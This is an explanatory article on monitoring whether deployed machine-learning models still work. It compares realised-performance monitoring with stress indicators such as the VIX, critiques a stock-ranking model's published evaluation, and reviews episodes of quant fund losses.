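# Monitoring whether a deployed model still works: realised performance and environmental stress indicators

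## What does it mean for a deployed model to stop working?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes a description of a case (the input) and returns a prediction. A bank's model might take an applicant's income and debts and return the probability that a loan will go unpaid. A fund's model might take recent prices and return a score for each stock, so that the fund can buy the highest-scoring ones. A model is deployed once people or software act on its predictions. From then on, it receives cases that nobody selected for it, and conditions keep moving further from those that produced the examples.

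Ordinary software usually fails visibly, as when a page does not load or a program crashes. A deployed model can go wrong while every server responds on time and every output has the right format. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) call these silent failures. Monitoring is meant to find them. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) sort monitoring into six categories. One of them, functionality monitoring, addresses the question "Does the system continue to work as intended?" The others concern stable service, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale effects.

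### Loss, and what to compare it with

Suppose a shop uses a model to predict, for each parcel it sends, whether the parcel will arrive late. The label is the true outcome against which the shop scores the prediction: late or on time. The loss is a number for how bad one prediction was, given its label. The simplest version is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The expected loss is the average over all the cases the model could meet under present conditions:

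R_t(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P_t

Here f is the model, X the input, Y the label, ℓ the loss, and P_t the joint distribution of inputs and labels at time t. Operators can't observe the expected loss, so they estimate it from cases whose labels have arrived, and small samples give rough estimates. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, 8 errors in 100 predictions give an estimate of 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.15.

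A model has stopped working when its expected loss is too high, and what counts as "too high" depends on three choices. One is the metric, because the same model can score well on one metric and badly on another. For example, if a tenth of parcels arrive late, a model that always predicts "on time" is 90% accurate but identifies none of the late parcels.

Whether a model has stopped working also depends on the baseline it is compared with. The shop's model is wrong about 8% of parcels, only two percentage points better than the rule "always say on time", which is wrong about 10%. In a stormy week, 20% of parcels are late and the model's error rate rises to 12%. That is 50% higher than its own earlier rate, but the model's lead over the rule has grown to eight percentage points. An operator who has not chosen a baseline beforehand cannot say whether the model failed that week.

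Last, whether a model works depends on what it is used for. An error rate of 8% may be acceptable for an estimate on a web page but far too high for deciding which hospital deliveries need a courier. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, published with two other US agencies in April 2026, defines "outcomes analysis" as comparing a model's outputs with what happened and judging the result against the model's objectives and business use. According to the guidance, a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. The guidance is not binding and does not cover generative AI.

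### Input shift, concept shift and plain faults

The probabilities in P_t split into two factors, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X). P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y | X) is how likely each outcome is for a given input. A change in P(X) is an input shift (also called "data drift", "feature drift" or "covariate shift"), and a change in P(Y | X) is a concept shift (or "concept drift"). In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) write these as P(X_old) ≠ P(X_new) and P(Y | X_old) ≠ P(Y | X_new).

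The parcel model shows why the difference matters. Suppose it errs on 5% of city deliveries and 20% of rural ones, and 80% of parcels go to cities. Its expected loss is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08.

- **Input shift.** The shop advertises in farming regions, and half its parcels now go to villages. The expected loss rises to 0.125, although no given delivery takes longer than before. Had the campaign won over city customers instead and raised their share to 95%, the loss would have fallen to about 0.058.
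- **Concept shift.** The carrier closes its night sorting shift. The same addresses, weights and order times now lead to later arrivals, and the error rate on city parcels goes from 5% to 15%. The expected loss doubles to 0.16, while the inputs look exactly as they did.
- **A plain fault.** A software update starts to send the distance to the depot in miles instead of kilometres. The world is unchanged, but the model receives a false description of it.

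The remedies differ too. New training data can help after a concept shift, but after a fault the shop needs to repair the feed. Retraining on the corrupted distances would build the error into the model.

Statistics alone may not be enough to distinguish the cases. Leest and colleagues describe a website whose model predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, triggering an alert. A marketing campaign for older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, which is harmless. A competitor's flash sale may have changed how younger users behave, which calls for retraining. Or an unannounced change in the data format may have corrupted the logs. The alert is the same in all three cases, so the engineer has to check campaign calendars, error logs and the market to find the cause.

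### Four kinds of signal

Operators have four places to look for trouble, and each becomes readable at a different time.

| Signal | What it reads | In the parcel shop | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental stress indicator | Conditions around the model, with no account of its predictions | Storm warnings | At once, often before the prediction |
| Input monitoring | Current inputs, against those of a reference period | Share of rural addresses | Once enough inputs have arrived to compare |
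| Model confidence | The certainty the model attaches to its own outputs | Share of predictions near 50:50 | With each prediction |
| Realised performance | Past predictions, against their labels | Share of last week's predictions that proved wrong | After the label arrives |

The wait in the last row is called the maturation lag. It is a few days for a parcel, 20 trading days for a forecast of a stock's return over the next 20 trading days, and up to two years for a two-year loan. A label is matured once its wait is over, and a realised-performance monitor can use only matured labels.

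Waiting for the labels makes it possible to estimate the expected loss directly, because that loss depends on both predictions and outcomes. None of the faster signals contains the outcome, so they are proxies, useful only as far as they happen to follow the loss. A storm warning is the same for every delivery model in the region, whether that model is working or failing. The model computes its confidence from the inputs, so if the carrier closes its night shift and the inputs don't change, the confidence figures don't change either.

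Proxies are nonetheless popular. An earlier review of 136 studies, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), found that nearly half used no true labels. Besides tracking inputs and confidence, some of the methods run a second model on the same task and treat disagreement between the two as a sign of error.

### Reading the VIX, and scoring a signal

The best-known environmental stress indicator in finance is the VIX, which measures the volatility that S&P 500 option prices imply for the next 30 days. The VIX is an annualised percentage, so a value of 20 corresponds to a typical move (one standard deviation) of about 20 × √(30/365) ≈ 5.7% over those 30 days, and a value of 40 corresponds to twice that.

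Whether a VIX of 22 is high depends on the recent past, so traders often convert the level into a trailing percentile, the share of days in some preceding window on which the VIX was lower. If the window is 252 trading days, about one year, and today's 22 exceeds the reading on 227 of them, it is at the 90th percentile. After a year of higher readings, 22 might exceed only 76 of them and be at the 30th percentile.

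*Multiplicative Contractions, Additive Recoveries* (2026), a study of how risk exposure changes over time, sets its stress threshold at the 90th percentile of the VIX over the full sample. This threshold is 29.1 and marks 35 of 351 months as stressed. It suits historical description, but a trader in 2000 could not have known it because it depends on later data. A live gate, meaning a rule that suspends a model when a signal crosses a threshold, must use a trailing percentile, calculated only from data available at the time.

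Judging whether such a signal detects failure requires a measure of whether the model was working. For models that rank stocks, this is usually rank correlation, or RankIC, which is the correlation between the model's ordering of the stocks and the ordering of their later returns. With n stocks and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the gap between a stock's two ranks. Suppose a model ranks five stocks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and their returns rank 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four stocks are off by one place, so Σd² = 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The measure ranges from −1 for an exactly reversed ordering to 1 for a perfect one. Real values are far smaller than in this example. *When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) reports an average of 0.064 at a 20-day horizon for a ranking model that made money in simulation.

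AUROC measures how well the signal separates days when the model fails from days when it works. It is the probability that the signal is higher on a random failing day (a positive case) than on a random working day (a negative case). Suppose the VIX stood at 31 and 18 on two failing days, and at 25, 16 and 14 on three working days. This gives six pairs of a failing and a working day. The reading of 31 is higher than all three working-day readings and 18 is higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the signal tends to be higher when the model is working.

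AUROC does not depend on how rare failure is, but the share of warnings that are false alarms depends on it heavily. A false alarm is a warning given while the model is working. Suppose a gate fires on 80% of failing days and 20% of working days. In a year of 250 trading days with 25 failing ones, it gives 20 correct warnings and 45 false alarms. With only 5 failing days, it gives 4 correct warnings and 49 false alarms. The gate is equally good at telling failing days from working ones in both years, but in the second, an operator who stops the model at every warning is nearly always stopping one that works.

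### Stress without failure, failure without stress

A stress indicator measures conditions, but the operator needs to know whether the model works. Conditions can be stressed or calm, and the model can work or fail in either, which gives four combinations. The table divides the 250 days, including the 25 failures, among them.

| | Model working | Model failing |
|---|---|---|
| **Stress** | 45 days: false alarm | 20 days: correct warning |
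| **Calm** | 180 days: correctly silent | 5 days: missed failure |

The indicator is right when stress and failure occur together or when neither occurs. Stress without failure is a false alarm, and failure without stress is a missed failure. Lowering the threshold for stress catches more failures but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors unless every reading on failing days is higher than every reading on working days.

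Counting correct days is a poor way to judge this indicator. It is right on 200 of 250 days, but an indicator that never gave a warning would be right on 225. A better test is whether more failures fall in the stress row than we would expect by chance. Stress covers 65 of the 250 days, so if it were unrelated to the model's failures, about 6 or 7 of the 25 failing days would fall under it, but 20 do. These numbers are invented and favourable to the indicator, and only a record of the particular model's results can show how a real one compares.

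Both errors occur in practice. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) lists three periods, 2019 and each half of 2023, in which a gate based on the VIX percentile gave false alarms while a stock-ranking strategy was profitable. As an example of the opposite error, Sanderink's ranker lost most of its 20-day ranking ability in 2024, during a rally in AI-related shares. Sanderink concludes that a model can fail without an extreme VIX.

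### What operators track

Recent reviews show that monitoring focuses far more on conditions and inputs than on the relation between inputs and outcomes. In the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, sources most often monitored operational performance (speed, errors, cost), input shift, safety and shifts in the model's outputs. Many also monitored predictive performance. Concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, came last, with two of the 94 sources.

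That last figure probably overstates the neglect of concept shift, because a team that tracks its error rate will notice a harmful shift without calling it that, and the review counts such a team under predictive performance. In the 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues, which left out language models and did not require evidence of real deployment, concept shift ranked second among the aspects of model behaviour, behind performance. Missing labels are a clearer obstacle. In the 2026 review, 15 sources reported them as a problem and 8 offered a workaround, mostly proxies whose reliability is still uncertain.

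There is little evidence that monitoring methods work. In the 2026 review, 78 sources presented a monitoring method or tool, but 45 of them gave no formal evaluation and only nine had evaluated theirs in live production. Rao and colleagues likewise describe best practice, validated methods and even a common vocabulary as being at an early stage.

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. Poor model performance, which monitoring is meant to catch, was the most common problem in use, at 38%, ahead of slow responses at 25%. About 77% said they monitored their systems, and about three quarters of that group had met problems in operation, against roughly half of those who did not monitor. Teams may start monitoring because something has gone wrong, but the gap could also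 arise because teams that do not monitor miss some failures. Those who did monitor complained of false alarms and the resulting alert fatigue. Identifying and fixing a problem took one or two days according to 44% of respondents and three days or more according to about two fifths, though these times exclude failures that nobody noticed.

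## Did the VIX show when a stock-ranking model had failed?

Monitoring methods are seldom tested against a real model's failures, but the VIX has been, in two papers that Ursina Sanderink published in 2026 about the same stock-ranking model. The February paper proposed a gate based on the model's own past results and compared it with the VIX and two other measures of volatility. The July paper, *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, repeats the comparison more cautiously and adds confidence intervals. In both, realised performance does much better than the VIX. But the test mostly measures how the model did a month earlier, and its VIX figures do not match published VIX data.

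### The ranker and its fall in 2024

The model uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a long series of small trees in which each one corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Every trading day it scores up to 100 US stocks (84 on average) with some exposure to AI, in fields from chips and cloud computing to robotics and digital health. The label is a stock's return over the next 20 trading days minus the return of QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. Each trading day gives one rank correlation between scores and labels.

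The record runs from February 2016 to February 2025. Sanderink refitted the model every month on earlier data, leaving a gap of 90 trading days before the new predictions so that training and test returns could not overlap. All thresholds and settings came from the years up to 2023. The 284 trading days from January 2024 on served as a holdout, which Sanderink evaluated once, with everything fixed. In that period the average rank correlation collapsed:

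| Forecast horizon | 2016–2023 | January 2024 – February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trading days | 0.072 | 0.010 |
| 60 trading days | 0.160 | −0.005 |
| 90 trading days | 0.192 | −0.021 |

At the 20-day horizon, which the rest of the analysis uses, the median fell from 0.091 to 0.017. The ranker failed the acceptance test in the July paper, which had set 0.04 in advance as the lowest acceptable value. The rank correlation was still positive on 56% of days in the holdout, compared with 66% over the whole record, so the model had not become reliably wrong. The stocks' returns were more spread out in the holdout than before, so the stocks had not become harder to tell apart either.

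All the results come from simulations on historical prices. Sanderink drew up the list of eligible companies with hindsight and applied it to the whole period, so some stocks are in the 2016 data because they later became AI winners. That probably inflates the model's returns, but it matters less for judging which signal tracks the model's good and bad periods. A more direct concern is that Sanderink designed the gate after seeing the kind of failure that occurred in 2024. The February paper also describes the model as having seven inputs and the July paper as having 39, yet both report the same average rank correlations.

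### Signals against matured outcomes

To compare the signals, Sanderink calls a day good if the newest matured rank correlation is above zero, and bad otherwise. The main signal is a combined index. Its largest part is a running average of matured rank correlations, weighted towards recent values, and it subtracts small penalties for unusual inputs and for disagreement with a second model. Sanderink converts the VIX to a trailing percentile over 252 trading days.

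In the table, an AUROC above 0.5 means that a signal differed on bad days in the expected direction, which is higher for the VIX and the volatility measures and lower for the realised measures. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals from the July paper.

| Signal | Whole record | Holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.721 (0.671–0.775) | 0.750 (0.624–0.845) |
| Realised average alone | 0.715 (0.665–0.769) | 0.698 (0.549–0.825) |
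| Market volatility, past 21 days | 0.596 (0.532–0.661) | 0.569 (0.406–0.757) |
| Average stock volatility, past 20 days | 0.590 (0.526–0.652) | 0.460 (0.249–0.666) |
| VIX percentile | 0.449 (0.381–0.510) | 0.504 (0.349–0.648) |

These scores do not show that the combined index can forecast whether today's predictions will work. The newest matured rank correlation comes from predictions the model made 20 trading days ago, and the realised average uses the same series of outcomes. The test therefore largely measures the index against information it already contains. When Sanderink tested it against the same day's predictions, whose outcomes would arrive 20 days later, the combined index scored 0.523 and the realised average 0.519, both barely better than guessing.

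The intervals are wide because the days are not independent observations. A 20-day return that starts today shares 19 of its 20 days with one that starts tomorrow. Sanderink therefore resampled the record in blocks of 20 consecutive days. Sanderink estimates the effective sample size by dividing the number of days by 20, which gives roughly 111 for the whole record (2,218 usable days) and 14 for the holdout (284 days). Sanderink treats the holdout intervals as directional only, because block resampling tends to make intervals too narrow when there are so few blocks.

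On the whole record, the combined index clearly outperforms every volatility measure on this target, but in the holdout its interval overlaps those of all three. The February paper describes the VIX as worse than random, but the interval around the VIX's score of 0.449 includes 0.5, the score expected by chance. Average stock volatility scores 0.460 in the holdout. Sanderink interprets this as a reversal, in which the model does better when stocks are more volatile, and offers an economic explanation. But the interval runs from 0.249 to 0.666, which also includes 0.5, so there may be no reversal.

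Market volatility did carry some information over the whole record, since its interval lies above 0.5. It is as much an environmental stress indicator as the VIX. The papers' broad conclusion that market conditions give little information about this model fits the VIX row better than the market-volatility row.

AUROC also doesn't measure how a gate performs at its chosen threshold, but the February paper gives the counts needed to work this out. The gate was open on 1,171 days, of which 937 (80%) were good, and closed on 1,047 days, of which 520 (just under 50%) were bad. It therefore caught about 69% of the bad days, but about half its warnings were false alarms. The July paper calls the 80% "bad-day precision", although on these counts it is the share of open days that were good. Bad days made up 34% of the whole record, so they were more common when the gate was closed, but by much less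 than the label suggests.

### Persistence, and whether the test was fair to the VIX

Sanderink calls the headline AUROC a "persistence measurement", and the correlation of about 0.87 between one day's matured value and the next supports that description. Much of that correlation comes from overlap between the returns, so any average of recent values will resemble the newest one.

The newest value has about 2% of the weight in the realised average, because the weights halve only every 30 trading days. But the 20 newest values together have about 37%, and each shares at least one day of returns with the outcome being tested. The average could therefore score well even if the model's skill never lasted longer than a month.

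An operator deciding whether to use today's predictions needs the model's skill to last longer than that, because the newest prediction with a known outcome is 20 trading days old. If the correlation of 0.87 faded at a constant rate, it would fall to 0.87²⁰ ≈ 0.06 over those 20 days, which is consistent with the near-random score of 0.523.

The July paper has one exception. On 84 days from January to May 2024, the realised average scored 0.836 against the same day's predictions, compared with 0.508 over the whole period from December 2016 to May 2024. One would expect a backward-looking average to help during a long failure, because the model that failed last month is still failing. But by the same division by 20, those 84 days amount to about four independent observations, too few to establish that the average helps in such periods.

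The alignment also affects the test of the VIX. The VIX measures expected volatility over the next 30 days, but the test pairs it with an outcome measured over the 20 days that have just ended. The test therefore doesn't show whether a high VIX today warns of poor ranking over the coming month, which is what a trader would want to know.

I don't think this misalignment is a complete handicap, because market volatility has it too and still scores 0.596. The VIX also tends to jump when share prices fall, so its value at the end of a bad month contains some information about that month. But the comparison still favours the realised average, which is scored on the target that suits it. A fair comparison would score both against the same day's predictions, and neither paper gives an AUROC for the VIX on that target.

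### Eight market windows

One long episode could dominate an AUROC that pools all days, so Sanderink also tested both gates on eight hand-picked windows between 2018 and 2024, five of stress and three of calm. The realised-performance gate counts as open if its average score over the window is at least 0.20. The VIX gate counts as closed if the VIX percentile is above 67 on more than half the days in the window. A gate is right if it is open when the window's average rank correlation is positive, or closed when that correlation is zero or negative. The table follows the July paper.

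| Window | Rank correlation | Days on which the realised gate was closed | Reported VIX percentile | Realised gate | VIX gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, calm | +0.088 | 61.8% | 63.6 | Right | Right |
| 2019, calm | +0.122 | 14.7% | 83.2 | Right | False alarm |
| June–Dec 2020, Covid recovery | +0.062 | 47.3% | 52.0 | Right | Right |
| Jan–Sept 2021, meme stocks | −0.040 | 73.4% | 95.8 | Missed failure | Right |
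| Jan–June 2022, inflation shock | −0.024 | 85.5% | 71.8 | Right | Right |
| Jan–June 2023, calm | +0.104 | 10.5% | 97.1 | Right | False alarm |
| July–Dec 2023, late rate rises | +0.034 | 39.7% | 94.3 | Right | False alarm |
| March–July 2024, AI rotation | −0.013 | 76.2% | 95.1 | Right | Right |

The realised gate is right in seven of the eight windows and the VIX gate in five. All three of the VIX gate's errors are false alarms. On these figures, a fund that followed the VIX gate would have missed no failure, but it would have stopped using its model in three windows when the model was working, including the two with the highest rank correlations.

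Eight windows are too few to show whether one gate is better than the other. In the five stress windows, each gate is right four times, and Sanderink reports no significant difference there. Across all eight windows, one gate is right seven times and the other five. A Fisher exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.57, so two equally good gates would often differ by at least this much.

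The verdicts also depend on the scoring rule, which uses the realised gate's average score but the VIX gate's state on a majority of days. The realised gate therefore counts as correctly open in 2018, when the model worked, although it was closed on 61.8% of days that year. Under a majority rule, the realised gate would still be right seven times, but its one error would be a false alarm in 2018 instead of a missed failure in 2021.

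The July paper discounts the missed failure of 2021 because −0.040 is within sampling noise for about 100 stocks. But the two failures that the gate is credited with catching were even smaller, at −0.024 and −0.013, so by the same reasoning they are hardly evidence that the gate works.

### Worse ranking when the VIX is high

Another table in the July paper gives a more favourable picture of the VIX. It sorts days by VIX percentile into three bands and reports the median rank correlation in each:

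| VIX percentile | 20-day horizon | 60-day horizon | 90-day horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 33 | 0.182 | 0.347 | 0.298 |
| 33 to 67 | 0.077 | 0.207 | 0.246 |
| Above 67 | 0.071 | 0.120 | 0.161 |

At every horizon, the model ranked stocks best when the VIX was low. The rank correlation between the VIX and the model's daily results was −0.115 at 20 days, so results tended to be worse when the VIX was higher, as expected. However, the AUROC of 0.449 is below the chance level of 0.5, which suggests the opposite relationship.

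Timing may explain part of the difference, because this table pairs the VIX with the results of predictions made the same day. If the VIX and those results were roughly jointly normal, a correlation of −0.115 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.55, which is weak but no worse than the combined index's 0.523 on the same kind of target.

The AUROC depends only on whether the rank correlation was above or below zero, while the band medians also reflect its size. Across the bands, the median drops by more than half but stays positive. A high VIX could therefore indicate that the model is weaker without indicating that it has failed. That would matter more to a fund that adjusts the size of its positions than to one that only switches the model on or off.

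### Checking the VIX percentiles

All of these VIX results depend on the trailing percentile, and the reported values look wrong. The first half of 2023, which Sanderink uses as a calm reference period, has the highest average of all, 97.1. The eight windows average about 80 when weighted by length, but over so many months a trailing percentile should average much nearer 50 unless the VIX keeps climbing.

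The VIX fell 45.63% over 2023 rather than continuing to climb, according to ConvexTrade's *VIX Index in 2024*, a summary of daily values. The index's first reading of 2024 was 13.20, so it must have begun 2023 in the low to mid twenties. GuruFocus' *CBOE Volatility Index (the VIX)* lists it at 13.2 on 21 June 2024, unchanged from a year earlier, and the yearly change in the 25 July 2024 entry implies about 13.9 in July 2023.

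| Window | Reported average percentile | Published VIX levels |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 97.1 | Low to mid twenties at the start, about 13.2 in late June |
| July–December 2023 | 94.3 | About 13.9 in late July, about 13 at the turn of the year |
| March–July 2024 | 95.1 | Between 11.86 and 19.23 throughout |

Cboe, which publishes the VIX, describes 2024 in the same way. Its *Index Insights* (2024) for May reports that the VIX was back between 12 and 14 after briefly nearing 20 in April. For July, Cboe reports low volatility until the middle of the month and a rise after that. GuruFocus puts the long-run median at about 17.6, so the VIX spent most of these five months well below its usual level.

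The VIX was falling in 2023, which produces low percentiles because earlier, higher readings stay in the window for a year. The figures for 2023 therefore can't be justified on the grounds that a low VIX can still have a high percentile if the year before was lower still. For 2024, ConvexTrade's monthly ranges limit how high the percentiles can be. The highest close in June was 13.33 and the lowest in April was 13.65, so the VIX was higher on all 22 trading days of April than on any day in June. No day in June can have been above the 91st percentile, whatever happened in 2023. On 21 May the VIX closed at 11.86, its low for the year. It had been higher on about 97 earlier trading days of 2024, so that day's percentile was at most about 62.

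Together, these limits make averages of 94 to 97 very hard to believe, but they do not prove that the five-month average is wrong. The evidence for 2023 is only a yearly change and a few dated values. The 2021 figure of 95.8 is also doubtful, because early that year the trailing window still contained the record readings of March 2020.

The papers disagree about whether the VIX was elevated during the 2024 failure. The February paper accepts that it was and argues that this reflected healthy differences between stocks in a strongly rising sector. The July paper says that ranking collapsed in 2021 and 2024 "without a volatility footprint", but its table puts the VIX near the 96th percentile in 2021 and the 95th in 2024. For 2024, published data support the July paper's text, not its table.

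Neither paper gives enough detail to identify the fault. The scale may have been reversed, which would turn very low percentiles into very high ones. Missing data could also be the cause, because Sanderink's code scores the VIX as one minus its percentile and replaces missing values with zero, which corresponds to the 100th percentile on that scale. Recomputing the percentile would settle the matter, and daily closes are available from Cboe and from the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, under *CBOE Volatility Index*.

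### What the check changes

With a low VIX in all three windows, the VIX gate would probably have stayed open. Its two false alarms in 2023 would become correct decisions, and its correct warning in 2024 would become a missed failure. Its score would rise from five to six correct decisions out of eight, compared with seven for the realised gate. If the 2021 percentile is also wrong, the score would fall back to five, with one false alarm and two missed failures instead of the original three false alarms.

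This weakens the papers' case that a VIX gate shuts down models that work, since the only remaining evidence would be the 2019 false alarm, whose percentile comes from the same series. It also strengthens the case that a model can fail while the VIX shows no stress. From March to July 2024, the ranker's average result was slightly below zero, and the VIX showed no sign of stress for most of that time.

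The AUROC of 0.449 and the table of VIX bands are unreliable for the same reason. If the whole series is reversed, the corrected AUROC is 0.551, with an interval from 0.490 to 0.619. The VIX would then be on the same side of 0.5 as market volatility, as expected, since the two usually move together. The pattern across the bands would also reverse, so the model would have ranked stocks best when the VIX was high. If the fault is confined to certain years, neither correction applies.

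The realised average's score of 0.715 was calculated without the VIX, so it is still valid, subject to the qualification about timing. The combined index uses the VIX percentile only as one of six inputs to a minor component, so an error in the percentile could change the index's score very little.

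## When do market stress and model failure coincide?

Sanderink's ranker is only one model and its VIX figures are doubtful, so other financial episodes offer a broader test. Some trading models lost money in calm or moderately tense markets because many funds were closing similar positions at once. Others failed in very volatile markets, where the volatility itself contributed to the losses. A stress indicator is much more useful in the second case.

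### August 2007: losses while the VIX fell

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares by computer model suffered record losses. They held long/short portfolios, buying the shares their models favoured and selling short the ones ranked low, which means selling borrowed shares to profit if the price falls. When the two halves of such a portfolio are equally sensitive to the market, a general rise or fall cancels out, and the fund's return depends mainly on whether the model ranked the shares correctly.

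Funds keep their positions secret, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulates a simple strategy of the same family. Every day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. The weight of stock i is −(R_i − R_m)/N, where R_i is its return on the previous day, R_m the average return and N the number of stocks. The strategy therefore predicts that the previous day's relative price moves will partly reverse.

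The table shows the strategy's results without borrowing. The VIX levels are calculated from Khandani and Lo's daily changes and the end-of-July close of 23.52 in ConvexTrade's *VIX Index in 2007*.

| August 2007 | Strategy | S&P 500 | VIX at close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.42% | 22.6 |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | +0.62% | 21.6 |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | +1.44% | 21.5 |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% | 26.5 |
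| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +0.04% | 28.3 |

The strategy lost 6.85% in three days, which is 6.85 / (0.52 × √3) ≈ 7.6 standard deviations, based on its 2006 daily standard deviation of 0.52%. On the first two days, share prices rose and the VIX fell. The VIX jumped on the third day, after more than half the loss had occurred, and was higher still on Friday, when the strategy recovered most of its losses. The VIX reached its highest close of the month, 30.83, on 16 August.

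Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund had to sell a portfolio of this kind quickly, perhaps because losses on credit investments had led its lenders to demand cash. Such a fund sells the stocks that similar models favour and buys back the ones they have shorted, which moves prices against every other fund with those positions. Borrowing magnifies the losses. In a 2008 follow-up with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, they give the example of a portfolio that ranks stocks by book value relative to price and, with eightfold leverage, would have lost 24% between the morning of 1 August and the close on 7 August. Funds with losses like that cut their positions, which caused further losses for the rest.

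The follow-up also suggests that trading volume is a better place to look for this kind of trouble than the VIX. Khandani and Lo used five common ranking factors, such as recent price gains, to explain the variation in trading volume across stocks. The factors never explained more than 5% of it in the first half of 2007, but they explained over 10% in early August, which suggests that funds were closing positions built on those factors. However, Khandani and Lo chose the measure after the event, and they describe their whole account as tentative because it rests on indirect evidence.

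The market was already somewhat stressed when the strategies failed in August 2007, though. The VIX was about 21.5 on 7 and 8 August, higher than on any day from January to June. A gate based on its trailing percentile would very probably have been closed already and would have avoided the losses. That may not have been pure luck, because the mortgage-market troubles that had unsettled investors may also have forced the first fund to sell. But the VIX did not indicate which strategies were at risk or when the selling would start.

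The same strategy did well in an earlier crisis. Russia defaulted on its government bonds on 17 August 1998, and the large hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered extreme losses in the following days. Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy lost money on only three of August's 21 trading days, and it gained 6.59% on 1 September. They note that such strategies usually earn more when volatility is high, because they profit from trading against temporary price swings. An operator who suspended the strategy during the crisis would have missed a good month.

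### Crowded positions in 2025 and 2026

The losses of summer 2025 were closer to a model failure in a calm market. From 1 June to 25 July, funds that use models to pick shares lost an estimated 4.2%, according to Goldman Sachs figures in MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025). US shares rose about 8% over the same period and set new records. MSCI, which sells stock indexes and risk models, calls market conditions "benign" and says volatility alone does not explain the losses.

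The losses built up steadily, without a crash. Stocks that many investors had shorted did unusually well, while profitable companies and recent winners, which such models tend to favour, lagged. MSCI also found that volatile, heavily shorted stocks gained more than its risk model predicted from the two characteristics separately, so a fund that checked its exposure to each one separately would have underestimated its risk.

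MSCI infers that funds were leaving crowded positions from the fact that stocks with similar characteristics had begun to move together less. It had no data on the funds' holdings, but its explanation is supported by Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025), which reports that Goldman Sachs told clients that funds' results had suffered as they tried to exit crowded trades, particularly short positions. Funds recovered around 30% of July's losses in the last week of the month, according to Morgan Stanley figures in Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025).

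Crowding caused losses again in 2026, in less settled markets. Mackenzie and Cooper's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* reports that systematic funds' return for the year fell from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8% in early July. That is a loss of about 3% in just over two weeks, mostly on bets against crowded parts of the stock market. Chipmakers' shares were swinging widely at the time. Yet the VIX was only 16.79 on 15 June, a week before the losses began, according to the Chinese newspaper report *美股恐慌情绪升温 VIX恐慌指数升至20以上* (每日经济新闻, 2026).

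In October 2026, a sell-off in AI-related shares hit several types of fund at once. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), a HedgeCo.Net report, gives Goldman Sachs data for human stock pickers, systematic funds and funds that combine several strategies. From the Covid pandemic to the end of 2025, there was no day when all three groups lost more than 0.8%. In 2026 there were three such days: 4 February, 28 July and 15 October. All three groups had invested in the same AI theme, and since human stock pickers lost money too, a fault in any one algorithm is an unlikely cause.

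The VIX reading of 30.04 on 20 November was its highest since 30 March, according to EconoTimes' *VIX Rises Above 30 as AI Investment Concerns Hit U.S. Tech Stocks* (2026), so the index was below about 30 on the July and October dates. Markets can still be quite stressed at levels below 30, so these two days are weaker evidence about model failure in calm markets than summer 2025 is.

October does illustrate why the VIX can understate trouble within the market. On 15 October AI shares kept falling while other shares supported the US market, as the Associated Press reported in *Wall Street steadies following jarring drops for AI stocks worldwide* (2026). The VIX covers the S&P 500 as a whole, and opposite moves cancel out within an index. For an index of many equally weighted stocks, each with volatility σ and an average correlation ρ between them:

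σ_index ≈ σ√ρ

If each stock's volatility is 40% and the average correlation is 0.5, the index has a volatility of about 28%. If the correlation drops to 0.1, index volatility falls to about 13%, although each stock moves as much as before. A long/short fund has removed most of its exposure to the index, so it is largely exposed to the moves that cancel out within the index.

### Momentum crashes: the danger after a fall

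Momentum strategies buy the stocks that have risen most over the past year and short those that have done worst. They are profitable on average but occasionally lose heavily. Daniel and Moskowitz found in *Momentum Crashes* (2016) that these losses tend to occur when the market rebounds after a fall and volatility is high.

Swedroe, in *The Downside Of Momentum*, quotes figures for two momentum crashes. In July and August 1932, the past losers returned 232% and the past winners 32%. From March to May 2009, the losers rose 163% and the winners 8%. The strategy lost money in both periods because the losers it had shorted rose several times as much as the winners it held.

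The market's fall creates the conditions for this loss. After a steep decline, the worst performers tend to be stocks that are very sensitive to the market, including those of companies close to bankruptcy. A rebound lifts them far more than it lifts the past winners. Suppose the winners now move 0.5% for each 1% move in the market and the losers move 2%. A fund that is long the winners and short the losers in equal amounts loses about 1.5% for every 1% the market gains. It would lose about 30% in a 20% rebound, even though it may have had little market exposure before the fall.

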